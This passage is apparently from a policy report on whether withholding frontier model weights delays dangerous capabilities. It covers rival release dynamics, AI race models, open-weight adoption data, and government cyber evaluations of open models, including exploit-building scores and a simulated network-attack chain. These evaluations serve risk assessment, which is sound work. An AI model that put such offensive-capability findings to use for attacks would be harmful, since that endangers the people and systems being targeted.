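Restraint can delay a capability's release even if some rival is sure to publish eventually. Suppose each of four rivals independently publishes a model with the capability at a constant rate, averaging once every 24 months. Commey shows that when substitutes arrive in this way, their rates can be added together. The combined rate is 4/24 per month, or one release every six months, so a firm that withholds finished weights delays the capability by six months on average.

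The time until the first rival release varies widely around its average. There is a 15 per cent chance that a rival publishes within the first month, and a 14 per cent chance that none does for more than a year. Eight such rivals would cut the average to three months. If the four rivals always released at the same time, the average would be the full 24 months.

The constant rate implies that a rival is no more likely to publish in the fifth month than in the first. If rivals trail the leader by a steady interval, the delay will be closer to that interval. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability, which happens to be of similar length, though Commey warns that a lag between release dates is not the time a particular attacker needs to get a usable substitute.

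The value of a six-month delay depends on the kind of harm. If the weights would enable a steady stream of attacks, the delay prevents six months of them even if defences never improve, because the later months are the same either way. If instead one group is planning a single devastating attack and will carry it out as soon as it has the weights, the delay only postpones it unless defences improve. If defenders remove a tenth of the remaining damage in each month of the delay, the attack does 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of the damage it would have done. But if they start work only after the first attack, the delay is worth no more than if defences never improved.

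Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that defenders benefit most from a new AI model when they get it before attackers do. In their formal model, a defender has to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build something that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch. Publishing the AI model speeds up both sides, but the attacker still finishes first. Withholding it from everyone leaves both with the previous generation, so the defender gains no advantage.

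They apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners before any public release. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. In their calculation, the best head start is 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with immediate public release. That length is uncertain, because the capability figures are estimates from a panel of five AI-simulated experts, and a version with one flaw instead of two gives about 12 weeks. The calculation also includes only one laboratory. With four rivals like those above, there is about a 40 per cent chance that none publishes within 168 days.

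Commey includes that kind of competition. If defenders finish their work at a constant rate μ and attackers obtain a substitute at a constant rate λ, the chance that the defenders finish first is

μ / (μ + λ),

provided the developer itself never publishes. Suppose rivals' releases are the attackers' only source and the first comes after six months on average. Defenders who need three months on average have a two in three chance of finishing first, and defenders who need a year have one in three. A long embargo can't make up for slow patching.

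The same analysis gives opponents of restraint a better argument than the claim that it is pointless. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model delays the defenders more. For example, a foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights or train its own model on the outputs of a closed one, which a small hospital can't do. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding does nothing to that state and can be justified only by what it keeps from less capable attackers, who often have no other source.

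Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards are best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, permanently controlled access in 18 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, is best in 8 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32 per cent with wide ones. The comparison is more useful for identifying the conditions under which each policy would be right. Severe misuse by low-skilled attackers matters at least as much as the speed of foreign rivals.

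### When rivals react

Under the assumptions so far, rivals ignore what the firm does. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing. If one of them announces in advance that it will withhold, the others might become more cautious, or they might see an opportunity to publish.

| Situation | Each rival's chance of publishing | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|---|
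| The firm has no policy | 10% | 41% |
| The firm commits, rivals carry on | 10% | 34% |
| The firm commits, rivals become more cautious | 5% | 19% |
| The firm commits, rivals fill the gap | 15% | 48% |

Rivals' reactions matter more than the firm's own abstention. If each rival's chance of release rises from 10 per cent to only 12.3, the benefit of abstaining disappears. The benefit is more robust if the firm already has finished weights, since withholding them reduces the chance of a release from 100 per cent to 48 even in the last row. Rivals' reactions also change the delay. If the four rivals each speed up from one release in 24 months to one in 18, the average delay falls from six months to four and a half, and if they each slow down to one in 36, it rises to nine.

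*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) offers a reason why a rival might release its model when other developers hold back. It models developers who each want to be as far ahead of their best competitor as possible. A developer that opens its model gains from outside contributions and a better reputation, but its competitors can learn from the model. If everyone else is closed, a developer benefits from opening when its own gain exceeds the help it gives to its strongest competitor. This is most likely for developers who are well behind, since the leaders have little to learn from them. For example, if opening moves a laggard forward by two steps and the leader by one, the gap between them shrinks by one step.

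This explains why an industry of closed developers might not stay closed, but it does not show that one firm's restraint provokes another's release, because the gain from outside contributions is fixed in the model whether or not other developers are open. To show that, one would have to add that users and contributors who would have gone to the first firm's model now look for another. That seems plausible. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from records on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who open their models are apparently counting on longer-term returns, which could be larger when a competitor is absent.

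One developer's restraint could also lead a rival to keep its own model closed. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a firm opens its model if its lead over the best alternative is modest and keeps it closed if the lead is large. If a strong competitor drops out, the remaining firm's lead grows, and it might sell access instead of opening its model. The competitor would have to withhold its model entirely, since a closed model that customers can still use remains an alternative. Theory doesn't settle whether rivals will fill a gap, and the table shows how much depends on whether they do.

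### Races and visible caution

The best-known model of developers reacting to one another is about building AI, not publishing weights. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

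Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If two teams have half as much enmity, they return to full safety. Knowing more makes things worse: when two teams at the original settings know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises to two in three.

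Armstrong and colleagues don't ask what happens if one team commits itself to full safety, but their assumptions give an answer. Take the two teams that know nothing about capabilities. If one adopts full safety in secret while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster drops slightly, from 50 per cent to 44. If the careful team announces its choice and the rival believes it, the rival can afford to be safer too. With safety level t, the rival wins with probability 1 − t²/2, so it chooses t to maximise

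t × (1 − t²/2),

which gives t = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls to 12 per cent. The careful team even does better for itself than in the original race. It now wins safely one time in three, where before it won half the time and half of its wins were disasters.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a richer model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. The paper also finds that adding firms makes the race riskier. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would still hit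 any firm that dropped out alone. All of them could be better off under a common rule.

The hopeful result requires a rival that fears a disaster and was neglecting safety mainly to keep up. A rival that cares only about winning has no reason to become safer. Hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

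It is also uncertain how well these results apply to open weights. A firm that withholds weights can keep training models as fast as before and sell access to them, so withholding doesn't ease the pressure on rivals as slowing down would. The results apply only to the extent that developers compete by publishing weights, for example to attract users and outside programmers.

People seem to respond to each other's caution in an artificial race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants who each played a company. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also increased the winner's risk of losing everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

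Among the game's 338 participants, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor a player's general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. The opponent's last move mattered more. When the two players were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns are correlations from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The game also differs from a real release because its danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas most victims of a dangerous release would be outsiders.

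### Commitments that depend on others

If rivals respond to what a firm does, the firm can sometimes get them to hold back by making its own restraint depend on theirs. Suppose each of two firms gets 3 if it alone publishes, 2 if neither does, 1 if both do, and 0 if only the other does. If firm A promises to withhold whatever happens, firm B can publish alone and get 3 instead of 2, so it publishes. If A promises to withhold only as long as B does, B gets 1 by publishing and 2 by holding back, so it holds back.

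The threat deters B only if A can follow quickly. If A would take more than half of the period to respond, leaving B with the market to itself until then, B's average payoff from publishing rises above 2 and the threat no longer works. The threat also depends on B preferring mutual restraint to mutual release. A developer that would gain more from everyone publishing, perhaps because it sells the chips that run the models, won't be deterred by a threat to publish.

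Conditional promises become fragile as the number of firms grows. If five developers each promise to withhold their weights only while all the others do, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing in a given year, the arrangement survives the year with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. When it fails, all five may publish, whereas unconditional promises would have limited the damage to one release. Bostrom and colleagues describe a mirror image of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Here, that member would be the developer who considers the danger smallest.

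A firm could word the condition to limit the damage, promising to publish only after a rival actually has and to release nothing more capable than the rival's model. Then one mistaken release would not set off a series of larger ones. A promise that lapses as soon as the firm expects a rival to publish would bring back self-fulfilling forecasts.

The rivals also need to know what the promise is and believe it will last. In the model of a race between two teams, an announced commitment cut the chance of disaster to 12 per cent, while a secret one cut it only to 44 per cent. A policy that disappears from a company's website after a day, as DeepSeek's did, is probably closer to a secret commitment.

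## Adoption data from Llama to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

How much one firm's restraint achieves depends on how many rivals could publish comparable weights and whether people would use them. Counts of downloads, modified models and traffic provide some evidence on both questions. By these counts, people who built on open weights mostly chose Meta's Llama in 2024 and Chinese models by the end of 2025. Each count has gaps, though, and the most popular open-weight models are not the most capable ones.

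### From Llama to Qwen

In 2023, most people building on open weights started from Llama or from models by the French company Mistral. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track adoption since then across about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Their ATOM Project campaigns for stronger American open models, so a large Chinese lead helps their case, but Hugging Face's own figures also show a Chinese lead.

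One measure of adoption is each developer's share of new derivatives, which are models made by modifying another model, usually by fine-tuning it. Mistral's share peaked at 57 per cent in December 2023. Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and its share reached 44 per cent in August.

Chinese developers took the lead in capability a few months later. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged scores on four tests for each generation of models. In the first generation, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 became the most-liked model on Hugging Face.

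Qwen's rise took longer and went further. Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes. Lambert and Brand date the family's surge to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11 per cent. Total downloads shifted more slowly because they include downloads from past years. Qwen passed Llama only in September 2025, when each had about 325 million, but by March 2026 Qwen had 942 million and Llama had 476 million.

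### What a download count includes

Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. A programmer whose automated tests fetch a model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies the model once and serves a million customers adds one. Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

Most downloads are of small models. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which is roughly its number of weights. In Hugging Face's summer figures, as theCUBE Research reports them, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for about 1 per cent. Download counts therefore inflate the lead of any developer with many small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion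 parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models that Lambert and Brand track from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Release thresholds mostly concern large models, where the ranking is different. DeepSeek has 47 per cent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters. In May 2026 its R1 had the most downloads in that class, with 24.8 million, followed by Llama 3.1 405B, then almost two years old, with 20.6 million.

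To compare models of similar size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads after t days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model after t days.

After 180 days, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had about twenty times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads than the tenth-ranked model throughout. American developers can evidently still attract users when they publish a competitive model, even though Chinese model families lead in total downloads.

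Download totals vary a lot with the method. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), uses Hugging Face's weekly download records back to June 2020. Using that project's data, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that people downloaded small Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times in 2025. That is most of the total Lambert and Brand count for all Qwen models over more than two years. The two groups track different sets of models, and Lambert and Brand remove suspicious spikes from their older data. Praas and colleagues also stop counting a year after each model's release, which leaves out much of the use of older families such as Llama.

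Each country's share of downloads depends on how researchers classify the uploader. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports download shares from Longpre and colleagues for popular new models: 44.2 per cent for China, 27.9 for the United States, and 13.9 for individual users with no country attached. Many individuals upload compressed or adapted copies of a company's model. Someone who downloads such a copy of Qwen is using Alibaba's work, but the download may not count towards China's share.

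### Derivatives as evidence of what people build on

Derivatives are better evidence of intended use than downloads, because fine-tuning a model takes some effort. But counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source and method. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model that its uploader had tagged "Qwen". The summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the stricter count at 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the figure was above 300,000.

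Some derivatives reflect no human choice. Qwen seems to lead in new derivatives as early as June 2024, but Lambert and Brand attribute most of that month's jump to spam their filter missed. Automation is also a growing problem. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (pages that each hold one model, dataset or application) on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the platform's autumn report.

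| What is counted | Qwen | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of selected language models to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 942 million | 476 million |
| Downloads in 2025 of certain recent models (Praas and colleagues) | over 750 million, small Qwen2.5 models only | over 500 million, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 only |
| Hugging Face downloads in 2026, up to August (CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026)) | 2,045 million | 227 million |
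| Derivatives by summer 2026 (Constellation Research) | 151,448 | about 58,000 |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 69% | 11% |

Scientific papers offer a check that bots can't easily distort, because researchers have to name the models they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines papers on language models. Among those that used a single family, Qwen accounted for 49.9 per cent of the open-weight choices and Chinese models together for 60.5 per cent. That lead is clear but smaller than in new derivatives. But researchers have their own needs and may favour a family because earlier papers used it.

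### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models and counts the tokens, or fragments of text, each one processes. Token counts measure use directly, and large models do much better on them than on download counts. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled as much as 75.6 per cent of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in June 2025, when Mistral still had more total downloads than DeepSeek.

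The rankings also change much faster. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. The phone maker Xiaomi published a model in December 2025 and had 27.2 per cent the next month. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that by the summer of 2026 the six most popular models on the service, open or closed, all came from Chinese developers, including Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

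People may still have been using Llama when Meta's figure was zero. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten busiest open models each month, so any model below tenth place counts as zero. The data also excludes requests to models that people run on their own machines. This is a serious gap for questions about misuse, because someone who wanted to avoid a host's monitoring would run the model privately.

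### The position in December 2026

The most capable open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot offered it through its own service from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. At launch, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored it above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5. No earlier model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top.

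Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses such scores to calculate a capability lag, the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

| Model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
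| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

By this measure, Meta was closer to the frontier in July 2024 than DeepSeek was with R1. The lag also grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days. It scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, a level a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

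Other measures of general ability mostly give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions may have been in the models' training data, or developers may have tuned their models for well-known tests, so the usual figures could understate how far open-weight models lag.

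We can use Raschka's scores to apply the rule that restraint matters only when a firm's model would be the most capable one available. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, anyone with enough hardware could already download a higher-scoring model. Withholding Ergo would not have limited the general ability available to those people. It might have mattered to people with less hardware, since Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and needs much less memory than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

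Moonshot's decision mattered more because its model set a new high for open weights. Without it, the public would have had only the next-best open model, which by December scored at least as high as Ergo. Closed developers had taken 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's. This suggests roughly how long Moonshot's restraint could have delayed open weights at Kimi's level, though another open-weight developer might take more or less time.

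### How many developers could publish comparable weights

The argument against restraint holds only if at least one rival is able and willing to publish comparable weights. Able rivals are easier to count than willing ones, but the count depends on which models qualify as comparable. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* tracked 817 notable open models from 270 organisations in September 2026, but most of those organisations are irrelevant here because the tracker covers models of every size and purpose.

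By a strict count, about five developers in two countries have published models that recently scored near the top. Four are Chinese (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi), and the fifth is Amazon. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of the tasks in a software engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn report, the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and one point below the closed Claude Fable 5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a DeepSeek model among those that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook.

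A looser count adds developers with large or widely used models that could plausibly catch up within months, bringing the total to about a dozen in three countries. The additions are Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent in China; Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines, a start-up whose Inkling model has 952 billion parameters, in the United States; and Mistral in France. Meta's inclusion depends on whether it carries out its plan to open its most advanced model, since its recent open releases have been small.

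Other countries are further behind. According to Hugging Face, a South Korean government programme launched in mid-2025 named five developers to build competitive national models, and three Korean models trended on the site at the same time in February 2026, though trending is weak evidence of capability. K2-Horizon, from the Abu Dhabi institute IFM, scored 37.8 on Artificial Analysis's general index in September, while GLM-5.3, released the same day, scored 48.6.

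These numbers overstate how many developers decide independently whether to release a given capability. The seven Chinese developers in the looser count are subject to one government, which could restrain them all at once. Many American releases also rely on Chinese ones. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, says that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations, compressed copies or conversions of Chinese models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights, much of this American supply would stop improving too.

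Both counts leave out the developers most able to publish. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, fewer than the number of serious open-weight developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each match or raise the open-weight frontier by releasing the weights of a model they already sell. The 93-day lag exists only because all of them decline to do so. As long as they all hold back, each one's decision keeps its most advanced capabilities from people who want to run them without controls. If one of them released the weights of its best model, the others' restraint would achieve much less.

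### What the move away from Llama shows

Meta's decline is the closest these records come to a test of whether users can do without one firm. Meta released little after Llama 4 in April 2025, and its models dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten within four months. Use of open weights kept growing, with total downloads in Lambert and Brand's data rising from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. The claim that users will switch to a rival is therefore well supported for ordinary work such as coding or translation.

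However, Meta had not withheld any models. It published Llama 4, and people preferred other developers' models. Switching to a better model is easier than replacing one that has no equal. The old Llama weights also remained available, and about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026 were still based on Meta's models. If a firm withholds the most capable model, its would-be users have no equivalent until a rival catches up, and adoption data can't show how long they would wait or what they would do in the meantime.

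Popularity also doesn't show that two models are equally dangerous. Even general test scores can hide large differences between fields. In Hugging Face's autumn report, the best open-weight models nearly matched Claude Fable 5 at software engineering. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and most of the open models tested scored below 10, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63. Open-weight models could therefore be good substitutes for closed ones in programming but not in biology. Finding out whether rival open-weight models have similar dangerous capabilities requires separate tests.

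The people whose choices matter most to the argument are also hard to find in these figures. A group planning a cyberattack needs to download a model only once, and its download looks like anyone else's. A total of two billion downloads would look the same even if a few hundred such people would use only one particular model, or would give up without it.

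## Capability tests of how closely rival open-weight models match

The argument against restraint holds only if a rival's weights match the firm's own in the abilities that attackers want, and general test scores are weak evidence of that. In June 2026, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier, so debating limits on access to Claude Mythos Preview no longer made sense. The next month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government unit that tests AI models, compared Mythos Preview with GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at its release. On graduate-level science questions, Mythos Preview scores 93 per cent and GLM-5.2 scores 91 per cent. On a test of building exploits, which are programs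 that turn a software flaw into an attack, Mythos Preview scores 57 and GLM-5.2 scores 21.

### Why equal scores can hide unequal dangers

Some developers train a model partly on a stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, may leave gaps in the new model's dangerous knowledge, much as filtering the training data does. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at building exploits. One possible reason is that a stronger model that refuses to write exploits provides no examples for the new model to learn from.

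Differences between models are also hard to see on easy tests. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, for example, both score 95 per cent or more on each of CAISI's three tests of school competition mathematics.

Tuning for public tests can also inflate a model's scores. GLM-5.2 came within 6 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, but was 36 points behind on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. The two tests pose different kinds of problems, so tuning may not explain all of this difference. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

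Most tests consist of short, separate tasks, but an attack is a long sequence that one failure can end. Suppose a model gets a single try at each of 32 steps. If it succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it completes the sequence 19 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, that falls to 3 per cent. Laboratory work also takes skills that nobody has fully written down, such as noticing that a cell culture looks wrong, and a written exam can't test those.

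Results also depend on how the testers run a model. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The number of tokens a model may use can matter far more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates a model by the length of the hacking tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take human experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. For models released since 2024, this measure has doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger limit was worth about

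5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress. That is longer than any of the estimates below of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability. A comparison that gave one model a much larger limit than the other could therefore create a lag or erase one.

### How far open-weight models lag in cyber capability

In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

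Both researchers work with Epoch AI, and the ranking uses its cyber index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the index combines many tests, including 34 cybersecurity tests that Epoch added because its general index had almost none. The predicted score of a model on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch chooses the values that bring the predictions closest to the real scores, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. To find the lag, one looks up when a closed model first reached the open model's capability.

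Epoch rescales its cyber scores to rise at the same pace as its general scores, so they can't show whether cyber capability is growing faster than other abilities. This doesn't affect the lag in months between open-weight and closed models, because rescaling doesn't change the date on which a closed model reached a given level.

The lag depends on the date from which it is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the result as today's best open-weight model matching the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. A lag counted back from mid-October therefore includes about seven weeks in which the weights were already public. The lag between the two releases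 would be closer to five months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses release dates to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. It also had models attack a simulated company network in a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, but on the network it got only about as far as one released almost seven months before it. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

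CAISI combines its test results using nearly the same formula as Epoch, but it fits a difficulty for each question and uses the same slope for all questions. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task 91 per cent of the time.

| Cyber test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
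|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, combined tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These estimates cover different models and tests but roughly agree, which is a good reason to believe them. In internal tests, UK AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has probably shrunk. UK AISI warns that the trend may not last, because GLM-5.2 has caught up with models released before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

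It is less clear whether open-weight models lag more in cyber than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months in general ability, a longer one in cyber, and one of about seven months in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a shorter lag in cyber than in general ability. The model matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it, in cyber and GPT-5.2, released six months before it, in general ability.

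A model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an exploit it builds for each. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

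On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The real difference in capability is probably larger than the gap in steps, because later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and didn't penalise actions that would trigger an alarm, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it initial access.

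### How open-weight models compare with one another

One firm's restraint protects people only to the extent that its model is more dangerous than the most dangerous open-weight model from its rivals, so closed models are the wrong comparison for judging that restraint.

The leading open-weight models have differed noticeably on cyber tests. In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. On the network, GLM-5.2 stopped at step 11 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 more reliable over long sessions, where it recovered better from failed approaches and more often turned partial findings into confirmed results.

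The lead also changes quickly. GLM-5.2 held it in June, Kimi K3 took it in July, and GLM-5.3 led Epoch's ranking by October. That ranking came out before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether the best open-weight model on general tests is also the best at hacking.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about equally on general tests but differ in one area of risk. CAISI ran both on seven tests outside cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 had a simple average of 82.1 and DeepSeek had 81.5. Chance could easily explain the difference on any one of these tests.

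| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| Olympiad science (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| Mathematics, average of three tests | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| **Cyber:** CAISI's hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) |
| **Cyber:** UK AISI's short tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.6 | level with the older Opus 4.5 |
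| **Cyber:** UK AISI's simulated network | as far as Opus 4.5 | not as far as the weaker Sonnet 4.5 |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them, so the seven-point difference is rough. The simulated network separates the models more clearly. UK AISI can't tell whether models stall there because they lack hacking skill or because they struggle to carry out any long plan, but the reason makes little difference to someone planning an attack.

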